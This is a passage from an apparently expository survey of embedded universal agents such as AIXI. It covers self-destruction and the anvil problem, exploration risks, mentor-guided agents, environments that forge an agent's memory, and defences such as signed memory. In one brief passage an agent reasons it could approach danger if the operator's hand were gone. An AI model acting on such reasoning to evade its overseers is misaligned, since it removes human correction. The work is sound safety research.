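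With a constant 10% risk of destruction at each step, only about one agent in 38,000 survives 100 steps, so hardly any come near the limit. The shift in Theorem 10 matters more in practice because it begins the first time an agent survives a risk.

Both theorems assume that the agent considers $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ possible, and Theorem 11 also relies on AIXI's particular prior. An agent could avoid complete confidence in its safety if all its hypotheses included some danger. If it considered only worlds with a risk of 10% or 1% per step, long survival would convince it that the risk was 1%, but its estimate could never fall below that.

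### Dangers the agent never tries

AIXI can remain cautious about actions it has not taken. In an example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other takes the agent over a cliff to certain death. AIXI never jumps, so the true environment and a copy in which the fall is harmless keep predicting the same observations, and the ratio of their probabilities does not change. An agent that began with a 50% probability that the fall was deadly would still assign it 50% after a million safe steps.

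According to Martin and colleagues, AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it cannot die. An agent becomes sure that it cannot die only if it takes risks and survives.

This gives some protection against dangers the agent already suspects, but not against risks it takes without noticing. If each step of ordinary work carries a small risk of destruction, every day the agent survives makes it more confident that there is no risk.

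### The anvil problem

So far the agent could assign a probability to its death. A well-known objection to AIXI is that it cannot represent the destruction of its own program at all. In *Anvil Problem*, Fox traces this objection to a March 2008 comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote that AIXI would at some point "drop an anvil on [its] own head" to see what happened, because it could not conceive that an outside event might change its computation. He said the same of AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs up to length $l$ and running time $t$.

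The comment makes a claim about what AIXI can represent and predicts what it will do. Orseau's distinction in his interview with Muehlhauser, between damage to the agent's body and damage to its computation, supports much of the first claim, but the prediction does not follow. AIXI experiments only when it expects the reward to outweigh the loss, and losing its sensors, its limbs and all further reward is a large loss. Its inability to represent damage to its own computation matters more when the damage spares the body. If a magnetic pulse would scramble the processor but leave the camera and arms working, AIXI would expect to go on choosing well.

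*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a defender and a critic of AIXI, discusses several repairs. The defender first suggests pointing a scanner at AIXI's transistors so that it can learn how its hardware works. The critic answers that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings but still wouldn't treat its future choices as depending on the transistors.

The defender then proposes that the operators train AIXI by punishing it slightly whenever it approaches something dangerous, such as the edge of a cliff. The critic replies that this would teach AIXI to avoid small, brief punishments, when the real danger is the permanent loss of reward. AIXI might still suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom. It might also notice that punishments come when a person's hand moves towards a button, and conclude that it could approach the edge freely if the hand were gone.

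The last suggestion is to add a special symbol for death to the observations AIXI can predict. The critic objects that AIXI favours short programs, and that a program that prints the history so far and then the death symbol forever is longer than at least one program that prints the same history and then continues as before. If AIXI has never seen the death symbol, it has no reason to expect that symbol when an anvil falls.

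This objection is weaker than it looks, because AIXI can learn from dangers to other things. One commenter on the dialogue imagines an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places and shares data between them. Whenever one machine breaks, the agent can no longer observe or act there. A short program that describes this pattern would also predict what happens if every machine breaks. Another commenter, who had discussed the problem with Hutter, reported that Hutter thought it would not matter in practice, because AIXI would use its camera to watch itself act and would build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

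Fox mentions another possible repair, which changes how AIXI interprets actions it would not have chosen. Suppose AIXI chooses to raise its left arm, but an electrode in its processor makes it raise the right one. Under the usual definition, the altered action becomes part of the history, as if someone else had briefly taken control, and AIXI draws no conclusion about the electrode. The revised agent works out what it would have chosen and compares this with what it sees its body do. It can then learn that electrodes, heat or blows to its processor make the two differ, and infer that a falling anvil would make them differ permanently.

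The fix requires engineers to interfere with the agent's hardware in ways it can survive before they let it act freely. Such injuries leave evidence in the agent's history, while its death would leave none. But a real machine would only approximate AIXI's choices, so it might mistake its own past errors for outside interference.

### When the form of the program matters

The same blind spot can make an agent miss out on reward even when nothing threatens it. For example, a robot running AIXItl might carry goods worth \$1. A trader offers goods worth \$100 in exchange, but only if the first eight registers of the robot's memory hold a simple program that is certain to hand over the \$1 goods. AIXItl controls the robot's movements but not the contents of those registers, so it cannot meet this condition however long it trains, although a short, fixed program could.

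The problem can arise even if the trader can't read the program. In a variant, a partner and the robot receive 2 points each if they cooperate. The robot can get 3 by exploiting the partner, but it must first do a long computation that heats its processor. A wary partner refuses to cooperate with a hot robot, which leaves both with 1 point. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs before each action, so it is always hot, even when it intends to cooperate.

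Defenders of AIXI reply that the problem is how the designers connected AIXItl to the robot, since a robot that cannot turn right would also fail at some tasks. The designers could let AIXItl write to its own registers. But after the first step it might no longer be AIXItl, in which case proofs about AIXItl would not apply, and it would probably overwrite itself with something useless before it learned what the registers did. It would be safer to let each program it writes run for a while and then restore AIXItl from a backup. That might satisfy the trader, but the environment could still destroy the backup.

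A more fundamental reply is that AIXI's hypotheses already include worlds that ignore its actions after a certain time. In the earlier example with two buttons, a fault replaces the agent with a program that always presses right. AIXI could represent this as a world where the machine registers a right press at every later step, whatever AIXI outputs. It would then work out why pressing left first is a mistake, without identifying the program in the machine as itself.

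This reply works only for computable replacements, because every world that AIXI considers is computable. AIXI would also have to give worlds with such replacements enough weight before the first fault occurred. It might do so if it had seen the same fault in other machines, but its own uninterrupted history would favour the simpler hypothesis that its actions always count.

### Treating the agent's actions as part of the world

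In their paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter set out to replace such informal charges with theorems. They studied an agent they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside and uses its programs to predict only the observations. Joint AIXI uses programs that print the whole history, actions included, so it regards its own behaviour as something that the laws of its world might explain. Its probability for the next observation is

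$$\xi_{\text{joint}}(o \mid ha) = \frac{\xi_U(hao)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

where $\xi_U(x)$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the sequence $x$.

This makes each action evidence about the world. Suppose an agent can press left or right, and neither press affects its reward. There are two equally likely worlds. In one, the reward is always 1 and the agent has a 90% probability of pressing left. In the other, the reward is always 0 and that probability is 10%. Ordinary AIXI therefore values both presses at 0.5. Joint AIXI values left at 0.9 and right at 0.1, because pressing left would suggest that it is in the world with the reward. Wyeth and Hutter compare this to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news.

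Researchers had usually assumed that such an agent would fail to learn. Wyeth and Hutter proved a version of this for one of the simplest environments, which returns each action as the next observation. For some sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the correct observations tends to zero (Theorem 7), so its prediction errors add up without limit. By contrast, ordinary AIXI's model assigns the correct observations at least some fixed positive probability, however long the sequence.

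Normalising the model removes the failure. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised model's probability for the correct next observation tends to 1 in every deterministic environment that AIXI could consider, whatever actions the agent takes (Theorem 11 of their paper). They doubt that this result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

The repair has a drawback for an agent that can die, because normalisation makes the agent ignore death. The theorem also covers only histories in which the observations never stop.

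The negative result is also limited, because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume this because joint AIXI's choices come from a process more powerful than any program it considers, which makes them hard to analyze. The agent may never choose the action sequences that cause the failure, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. The paper also doesn't prove that AIXI would drop an anvil on itself.

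AIXI's hypotheses cannot include AIXI itself, and this is the objection that clearly still holds. Wyeth and Hutter favour an existing remedy, reflective AIXI, which uses a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. The oracle lets an agent consider environments that contain agents as powerful as itself. A computer can approximate at least one such oracle in the limit, and Wyeth and Hutter think researchers may have underrated the approach. Its serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

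Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own later actions. It assumes that the agent and the environment are independent, so it is less general than joint AIXI.

### Exploring until something breaks

If an agent might underestimate a danger or miss an opportunity, it seems natural to make it explore more. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues about curiosity and destruction shows why this can be fatal. In its stronger version, it concerns agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in every computable environment $\nu$, with probability 1,

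$$V^*_\nu(h) - V^\pi_\nu(h) \to 0$$

as the history $h$ grows. Here $V^\pi_\nu(h)$ is the value of the agent's policy from that point on, and $V^*_\nu(h)$ is the best value any policy could achieve from the same point. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the values are weighted averages of future rewards, so 1 is the highest possible value.

If such an agent has no way to approach a value of 1 in the true environment, every event will either happen or become inaccessible to it. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a computable policy would cause the event within a fixed number of steps with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The theorem does not depend on how destruction is defined. Destruction could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything.

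The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it gives up some course of action after trying it $n-1$ times, although the chance to try it keeps coming back. A second environment could behave exactly like the true one until the $n$th attempt and then give the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so the agent must eventually act optimally in it as well. But an agent that never makes the $n$th attempt has the same history in both environments. In the second, it keeps falling short of the value of 1 that it could achieve, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The agent must therefore make the $n$th attempt, and the same argument applies to every $n$.

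If each attempt at one of these courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the agent's chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. The agent can escape destruction only through incapacitation, where it stops getting opportunities to destroy itself.

Relaxing the standard to weak asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's shortfall to vanish only on average over time, helps only a little. The outcome is the same if the dangerous opportunity recurs at a positive fraction of all steps.

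AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can always take a reward of 0.5. Its other action has a 50% chance of never paying anything; otherwise, it pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. At the start, there is a 25% chance that the action already pays, so one try is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever pay is below 1%. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again.

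AIXI may miss a good reward if it stops exploring, much as the survival agent may never learn that a danger has passed. But if the action it avoids could also destroy it, stopping might save it. Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's behaviour reasonable in light of their theorem. However, how much an agent like AIXI explores depends on its prior, which isn't guaranteed to balance learning and safety well.

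Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always return to any state it has left, so that no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues warn that an algorithm designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically in an environment where some mistakes are permanent.

### Leaving exploration to a teacher

Mentee, the safer agent that Cohen and colleagues propose, hands control to its mentor at some steps and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected reward. The mentor could be a person or an existing system that the designers trust. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions and their results. Over time, Mentee hands over control less often because its prior leaves it only a finite amount to learn.

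Mentee, an agent that can hand control to a mentor, was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor at about 7% of steps.

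Alternatively, the agent could explore while a mentor blocks dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better when the mentor can recognise every danger in time. In a complex world, though, a mentor might avoid a deadly series of actions only because it is long and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger when the agent begins it.

Only Mentee's exploration is safe, and it is only as safe as the mentor. Mentee can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it wrongly expects an untried action to be good. The mentor's caution does little to prevent this, because Mentee learns about the world from observations and rewards and keeps its beliefs about the mentor's habits separate. If the mentor avoids a cliff, Mentee does not take that as evidence that the cliff is deadly.

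Cohen and colleagues compare the task to raising a child. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that most mistakes are survivable, accepting a broken arm but not a broken neck. They hope that by the time their protection ends, the child will know which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate.

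## Can an agent tell that its memory has been altered?

Every agent described so far chooses its actions using an accurate record of the past. But a real machine stores its history in the same world as its code, so the environment can alter both. In their 2012 paper on memory, Orseau and Ring kept the agent's code safe but let the environment rewrite the stored history at every step.

A false record can redirect an agent as effectively as new code. On the two-button machine, the agent begins 75% confident that left is the rewarded button. Suppose left is the rewarded button, but the environment writes into the agent's memory that it once pressed right and received a reward of 1. That entry rules out the possibility that left is rewarded. The agent now presses right and receives no reward, although its code and utility function are intact. Orseau and Ring suggest that altering memory might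 be a particularly effective way to change the behaviour of an artificial general intelligence.

### True and counterfeit histories

In the model, the environment outputs a whole history at each step, and this becomes the agent's memory at the next step:

$$m_{t+1} := o_t$$

The agent starts with an empty memory. Orseau and Ring first assume that it does not suspect that its memory has been altered and applies the usual recursion to whatever history it finds there, much as people generally do not suspect that someone has altered their memories.

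A history is true if it contains exactly one pair of action and observation for every step so far, and if each memory begins with the whole of the previous one, so that old pairs never change. Any other history is counterfeit. The definition must also assume, though Orseau and Ring don't say so, that each new pair records the action the agent really took.

For example, if the memory is (left, 1), (left, 0), the next true memory is those two pairs followed by a third. A memory of (left, 1), (right, 0), (left, 1) would be counterfeit because the second pair has changed.

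The agent cannot compare its memory with the previous one, because it has only the current one. But it has its code, and a deterministic policy gives exactly one action for each history. The agent can therefore go through the recorded observations in order and work out what it would have done after each. If any recorded action differs from the one it works out, the history is counterfeit (Theorem 1).

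Suppose an agent always presses left first, repeats a press that earned a reward and switches after one that did not. A record in which it pressed left, received 1 and then pressed right cannot be genuine, because the agent would have pressed left again. Checking the record against the agent's rules exposes the alteration whether the environment changed the second press or the first reward. However, passing this check does not prove that a record is genuine, because an altered record may also fit the rules.

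In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) built the same test into learning agents and called it a reality check. If the record contains an action that the agent would not have taken, the agent repeats one fixed action from then on. They proved that the check never changes an agent's behaviour on a genuine history.

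Their purpose, though, was to study environments that simulate the agent in invented situations and base its real rewards on what the simulation does. A frozen simulation is easy to predict, so the real agent has less to learn. The check significantly improved the performance of two common learning algorithms in two such environments, both built around a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. The real agents' memories stayed intact in these experiments. If the environment could write to the agent's memory, freezing would be a weakness, because a single planted action would disable the agent.

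### Cutting back the record

Theorem 2 describes an environment that the test never detects. The environment lets the agent act normally for $N$ steps, then deletes the last $N/2$ pairs and changes the last remaining observation. Then it lets the agent act for another $N$ steps and does the same again.

The record always passes, because every action left in it was the agent's real response to the observations before it. The altered observation comes at the very end, so the record contains no response to it yet. With $N = 4$, the record develops as follows:

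| Steps taken | Pairs before the cut | Pairs after the cut | Cuts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 100 | 52 | 50 | 25 |

The number of cuts and the length of the record both grow in proportion to time, so the record looks like an ordinary growing history.

Orseau and Ring point out that by altering the agent's memory, the environment can learn more from the agent than the agent can detect. Suppose the agent is selling something to a buyer who controls its memory. The buyer offers 50 and the agent refuses. The buyer erases this exchange from the agent's memory, offers 55, and keeps erasing and raising the offer until the agent accepts 70. The agent remembers only one offer, which it accepted, but the buyer knows roughly the lowest price the agent will take.

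### Adding a clock

An agent with a trustworthy clock would notice these cuts, because after 100 steps it would find only 50 pairs in its memory. To fool the agent, the environment has to supply a record of the right length. It must invent actions as well as observations, and each invented action must be the one the agent would have taken.

The environments in this part of the paper are computable and deterministic, but universal agents are incomputable, so an environment cannot run the agent's code to find out what it would do. It can keep forging records only if the agent's behaviour becomes regular enough for an ordinary program to reproduce. Orseau and Ring compared three of their agents on this point. They call the results "statements" and support them with arguments, because full proofs would need more formalism.

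The environment can fool the prediction-seeking agent without limit (Statement 1). Imagine two worlds that never alter the agent's memory, one where every observation is 0 and one where every observation is 1. The agent soon predicts perfectly in both, and Orseau and Ring argue that its actions are computable from then on. If this has happened in both worlds by step 10, a third environment can contain a table of the agent's first ten actions in each world and a program that generates the later ones. For ten steps this environment keeps an accurate record of 0s. At step 11 it replaces the entire record with the one the agent would have in the world of 1s, at step 12 it switches back, and it keeps alternating after that.

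Both records always have the right length and the right actions. After 1,000 steps, the environment has replaced the agent's whole past 990 times. The argument shows only that such an environment exists. Building it would require the table, and no general procedure computes a universal agent's choices.

The reward-seeking agent is vulnerable for a similar reason (Statement 2). In some environments it stops exploring and settles into a computable strategy, and the same construction then works. Making it explore more may not help, because it must still collect rewards at an ever larger fraction of steps, so in some environments it will follow a computable strategy most of the time. If the environment can predict when the agent does so, the argument still holds.

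No environment can fool the knowledge-seeking agent infinitely many times (Statement 3). If a program could always predict the agent's next action, there would be a world that matches the true one as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and differs from it as soon as the agent does anything else. The agent would never do anything else, so it would never learn which of the two worlds it was in. This contradicts Orseau's earlier proof that the agent's behaviour converges to the best possible for gaining knowledge. So no program can keep predicting the agent, and an environment that forges the agent's memory will eventually record an action the agent would not have taken.

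Orseau and Ring caution that a forger might not need to predict anything if it could turn a genuine record into a different one that also passes the test, for instance by swapping all the 0s and 1s. This swap fails because the agent's first action is always the same, but they did not show that every such transformation fails. A guarantee of only finitely many forgeries is also weak, because it sets no upper limit on their number, and even one may do harm.

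### Why encryption does not help in general

An agent cannot always prevent convincing forgeries of its history by encrypting it. Orseau and Ring point out that the environment writes the memory, so the agent can encrypt it only if the environment provides a way to do so. Many environments do not, including the two honest worlds above, which record plain 0s and 1s whatever the agent does. Also, whatever finite key the agent uses, some computable environment already contains it.

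Encryption becomes useful once part of the memory is safe. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) considers it more realistic that an agent has a small memory which the environment can neither read nor change, and a larger one that is vulnerable. The safe memory could hold secret keys for message authentication codes, which are short tags calculated from a record and a key. An attacker without the key cannot produce the right tag for an altered record. Whatever its goal, the agent would then have a reason to protect its safe memory.

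Tags alone would not prevent every form of the attack in Theorem 2. The environment could restore an old record together with its old tag, and the two would still match. To detect this, the safe memory would also have to hold a step count or the latest tag.

Engineers have proposed similar protection for current AI agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of their security, describes signed memory entries and a chain of digital fingerprints covering every action and observation. This protection also needs a key and a checker that the attacker cannot reach. Even an unprotected second copy of the memory can help. In tests described in *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), an agent often noticed altered notes when it could compare them with its conversation history, but never after a reset had removed that history.

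### When flipping a coin is better

In the traditional framework, an optimal agent can be deterministic, as AIXI is. Orseau and Ring's Theorem 3 shows that this is not true when the environment controls the agent's memory. They describe one environment in which every deterministic reward-seeking agent does worse than an agent that acts at random.

The environment can give the agent only two memories, $o_0$, which carries a reward of 0, and $o_1$, which carries a reward of 1:

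$$m_{t+1} = \begin{cases} o_0 & \text{if } t \le 2 \text{ or } a_t = a_2 \\ o_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent has two actions, left and right. From step 3 on, it gets a reward whenever its action differs from the one it took at step 2.

1. After the first step, the agent's memory is $o_0$. At step 2, a deterministic agent takes whichever action its policy assigns to $o_0$. Say this is left.
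2. The environment sets the memory to $o_0$ again. The agent has the same code and the same memory as before, so it presses left again. This matches its action at step 2, so the reward is 0 and the memory is once more $o_0$.
3. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent's average reward is 0.
4. An agent that flips a fair coin at each step has a 50% chance of differing from its action at step 2. Its average reward approaches 1/2.

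The paper states that with more than two actions, the random agent averages $1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, and Hibbard repeats this figure. But the construction rewards every action except the one taken at step 2, so the average should be $1 - 1/|A|$. With ten actions, this is 0.9 instead of 0.1. The two formulas agree only when there are two actions. The figure of $1/|A|$ would be right if the environment rewarded only one action, different from $a_2$. The theorem holds in either case, since any positive average is better than 0.

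An agent can do better than a fair coin in this environment. Suppose it presses left with probability 99% when its memory is $o_0$, and always presses right when its memory is $o_1$. It almost certainly presses left at step 2. It then keeps pressing left until, after about 100 steps on average, it presses right by chance, gets a reward, and finds $o_1$ in its memory. From then on it presses right and gets a reward at every step, so it needs randomness only to escape from $o_0$. If it instead presses right at step 2, it gets a reward about half the time. Averaged over both cases, its long-run reward is about 0.995 per step.

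The theorem also depends on the agent having no clock. A deterministic agent that knew the time could press left at step 2 and right from then on, and would get a reward at every step starting with step 3.

Hibbard compares the result to the game of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. A player who chooses predictably loses to an opponent who works out the pattern, while one who flips a fair coin wins half the time. The comparison is not exact, because the environment in Theorem 3 records one action and ensures that the agent has forgotten it, without needing to predict anything.

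A closer parallel comes from game theory. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes forgetfulness, in which a player forgets an observation or an earlier choice, from absent-mindedness, in which a player cannot even remember whether the choice has already come up. The standard example of absent-mindedness is a driver who passes two identical exits and cannot tell which one is ahead. In the usual version, the first exit is worth 0, the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 at each exit gets, on average,

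$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{4}{3}$$

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) state in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that a single player who remembers everything never does strictly better by randomising, but one with imperfect recall may have to randomise to do well.

This rule applies to a player who knows the game. Randomness can also help an agent that must learn what world it is in, even if its memory is perfect. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that, when values range from 0 to 1, no deterministic policy can guarantee that its shortfall from the best possible value will eventually stay below 1/4 in every computable environment. Kim and Lee's agent acts randomly on a small fraction of steps, and they prove that, under certain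 conditions, its shortfall eventually stays as small as its designers choose.

However, forgeries are harder to detect if the agent acts randomly. If it could have taken any action at any step, no recorded action can prove that a history is false, and an unlikely record can only make the agent suspicious. For example, if the agent chose between left and right by flipping a fair coin, 20 left presses in a row would have a probability of about one in a million, but the record could still be genuine. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy could check its past.

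### An agent that knows its memory may be false

Orseau and Ring then consider an agent that knows the environment can rewrite its memory. The agent cannot be sure what it has done, or even how many steps it has taken. Because of Theorem 3, they allow its policy to be random.

In principle, the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility, calculated before the agent has any memory and averaged over all the environments it considers possible. But this definition does not specify what the agent should conclude from the memory it has now.

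An agent that tries to work out whether its memory has been altered faces a regress. To choose an action, it must predict what it will do at the next step, after the environment has given it a new memory. At that step it will not know which memory came before, so it will have to consider every past that could have led to the memory it has. Those pasts depend on what it would have chosen in them, which depends on what it expected to happen next. AIXI avoids this regress because it knows its past for certain and only has to predict the future.

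Orseau and Ring begin with the simpler case of an agent that only watches. They define the probability of finding oneself with the memory $m$, at some unknown time, as

$$\rho^*(m) := \sum_{q} w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,q_t = m} \gamma_t$$

Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, $q_t$ is the memory it produces at step $t$, $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of the step weights. An environment that always produces $m$ contributes its full prior weight, while one that produces $m$ only once contributes only that step's share of its prior weight. The agent can compare these contributions to judge which environment it is probably in.

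The steps cannot all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the total has to be finite. Earlier steps therefore tend to count for more, and the choice of weights can decide the answer. Suppose two environments are initially equally likely. One produces the memory $m$ at the first three steps and never again, and the other produces it at every step from the fourth on. If each step has half the weight of the one before, an agent with the memory $m$ is 87.5% confident that it is in the first environment. If each has 99% of the weight of the one before, the agent is 97% confident that it is in the second. The agent's memory gives it no reason to prefer either set of weights.

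For an agent that acts, Orseau and Ring avoid the regress by considering every action sequence the agent could have taken under any policy. The inner sum now runs over all steps, and each step's weight is multiplied by the fraction of action sequences of that length after which the environment produces $m$, as if the agent had chosen its past actions uniformly at random.

One of their examples compares two environments for an agent whose actions are 0 and 1. The "copycat" environment records the agent's actions as its memory. The other environment adds a 1 to the memory at every step, whatever the agent does. Suppose the memory is a string of twenty 1s. In the copycat environment, only one of the $2^{20}$ possible action sequences leads to this memory, while in the other environment all of them do. If the two environments have the same prior weight, the agent considers the copycat about a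 million times less likely.

This conclusion can be badly wrong. In the copycat environment, an agent with a good reason to choose 1 every time would certainly have twenty 1s in its memory after twenty steps. The formula doesn't reflect this because it omits the agent's actual policy, which Theorem 1 uses to detect forgeries.

Orseau and Ring offer their definition only as a suggestion. They mention other ways to weight the steps, and the option of counting only the first time an environment produces a given memory. They suspect there may be "no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities", and think this may be the deepest insight of their work.

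A long dispute in philosophy supports their suspicion. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Philosophers disagree about whether, when she wakes, she should think the probability of heads is 1/3 or 1/2. Orseau and Ring's two options lead to these answers. Counting every occurrence of the memory equally gives 1/3, because tails produces the same waking experience twice. Counting only the first occurrence gives 1/2.

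The agent may be able to act well without settling the question. Researchers have shown how to combine each answer with a suitable decision theory, and Tewolde and colleagues note that the policy that is best from the outset is stable under both combinations. An agent could therefore fix its whole policy in advance. But Tewolde and colleagues also show that finding such a policy is computationally hard (NP-hard), even in games where the player takes at most three actions and can never tell the decision points apart. A real machine could not ignore this difficulty as a universal agent could, because a universal agent has unlimited computing power.

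### When the code can change too

All these results assume the agent's code is safe. If the environment can alter both the code and the memory, Theorem 1 no longer holds. A recorded action that the agent would not take now may be a forgery, or it may be the genuine choice of an earlier program. Orseau and Ring raise this problem in their conclusion but do not try to solve it.

Passing the test means even less in this case, because the environment can choose code that matches the record. It could write a history of a hundred right presses and install a program that always presses right. That program would find that every recorded action matches what it would have done. Hibbard's safe memory would not help if the new program did not consult it.

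The agent must also decide how far to trust its own later choices. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) studies an agent that predicts its future actions instead of assuming that it will control them, so it can allow for interference with its choices. However, it may not trust itself even when nothing is wrong. In one example, an agent wants to reach another island and could easily swim there, but it may never jump in because it is not certain that it would choose to swim once it was in the water. Wyeth offered a theorem that such an agent does nearly as well as possible if it trusts itself enough, but he has since marked the proof as broken.

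## What is left of the agent when the environment also computes it?

If an environment can rewrite an agent's code and memory, the only part of the agent it cannot alter is the device that runs the code. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring first stored the whole agent in the environment, then removed this last protection by letting the environment run the agent too.

### The best program for a given machine

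"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" built on two earlier accounts of what makes an agent good. In one, the computer scientist Shane Legg proposed scoring an agent by the average reward it would collect over computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. The theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest score, but a machine that followed AIXI's definition would compute forever and never act.

A perfect chess player would make the best move in every position, but no real program can finish the search this requires in time. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian therefore ask which program does best among those that a given machine can run. Orseau and Ring describe a machine that runs the agent's program for a fixed time at each step, such as a hundredth of a second. If the program has not produced an action by then, the machine takes a default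 one. The environment cannot affect the machine itself.

### Storing the agent in the environment

In Orseau and Ring's space-embedded model, $\pi_t$ stands for everything in the agent's storage at step $t$, both program and memory. Each step has two halves:

1. A device outside the environment runs $\pi_t$, which produces a proposal $\pi'_t$ for what the storage should contain next.
2. The environment reads the proposal and writes the actual contents, $\pi_{t+1}$.

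The model no longer needs separate actions and observations. A command to move a robot's arm can be part of the proposal, and a camera image can arrive as part of the new contents. If $h$ is the record of all contents and proposals so far, its value is

$$V(h) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h\pi'_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h') + V(h')\big], \qquad h' = h\pi'_t\pi_{t+1}$$

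Programs may act at random, so $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$ is the probability that the current program proposes $\pi'_t$. The factor $\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h\pi'_t)$ is the probability that the environment then writes $\pi_{t+1}$. The utility function is $u$, and $\gamma_t$ is the horizon weight of step $t$.

In equation 4 of the 2011 paper, the agent's original code looked for the action with the highest value. The new equation contains no maximum because it only evaluates a given program. Orseau and Ring define the best agent as the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value.

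### An environment that pays every program but one

The proof that no reward-seeking agent can match every other agent in the long run, once the environment contains its code, is short:

1. Take any program $\pi$. Its text is finite, so an environment can contain a copy of it.
2. Let the environment $q$ compare the agent's initial program with this copy. If the two match, $q$ gives a reward of 0 at every step. If they differ anywhere, it gives a reward of 1 at every step.
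3. In $q$, an agent that starts as $\pi$ has an average reward of 0, and every other agent has an average reward of 1. The gap never closes.
4. Since $\pi$ could be any program, every program has an environment in which all the others do better.

The environment has to go by the initial program. If it checked the current program at each step instead, an agent could escape by adding an instruction that does nothing.

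Agents outside the environment can also face hopeless situations. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes two environments in which the agent's first action decides whether it receives full reward or none. Whatever it does first, it fails in one of them. Asymptotic optimality ignores losses that the agent can no longer avoid. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proves that some agents achieve weak asymptotic optimality in every deterministic computable environment, for certain ways of weighting future rewards.

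That standard is too lenient to be useful in $q$, because $\pi$ meets it just as an agent in an inescapable trap does. Hutter's example also differs from $q$ in that the agent's own action causes the loss. In $q$, two programs that always behave identically can receive opposite rewards because their texts differ by one character.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) reaches a similar result for programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One program, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a program that always defects. The paper concludes that any useful notion of optimality must demand less than doing at least as well as every other program against every opponent.

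*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) suggests comparing decision procedures on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does. The environment $q$ is unfair in this sense, but so is the earlier case of the partner who refuses to cooperate with a hot robot. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives a similar example, in which a box destroys its prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent.

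Orseau and Ring's own definition avoids the negative result because it requires only the program with the highest average value under $\rho$. An environment like $q$ has to contain a description of the program it singles out. If $\rho$ gives more weight to simpler environments, $q$ gets little weight unless that program is also simple.

### Letting the environment do the computing

In the space-time-embedded model, there is no outside device. The environment runs the agent's program and also determines what becomes of the result, so the two halves of each step merge into one. Only the sequence of contents $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \dots$ remains, and the final definition is

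$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

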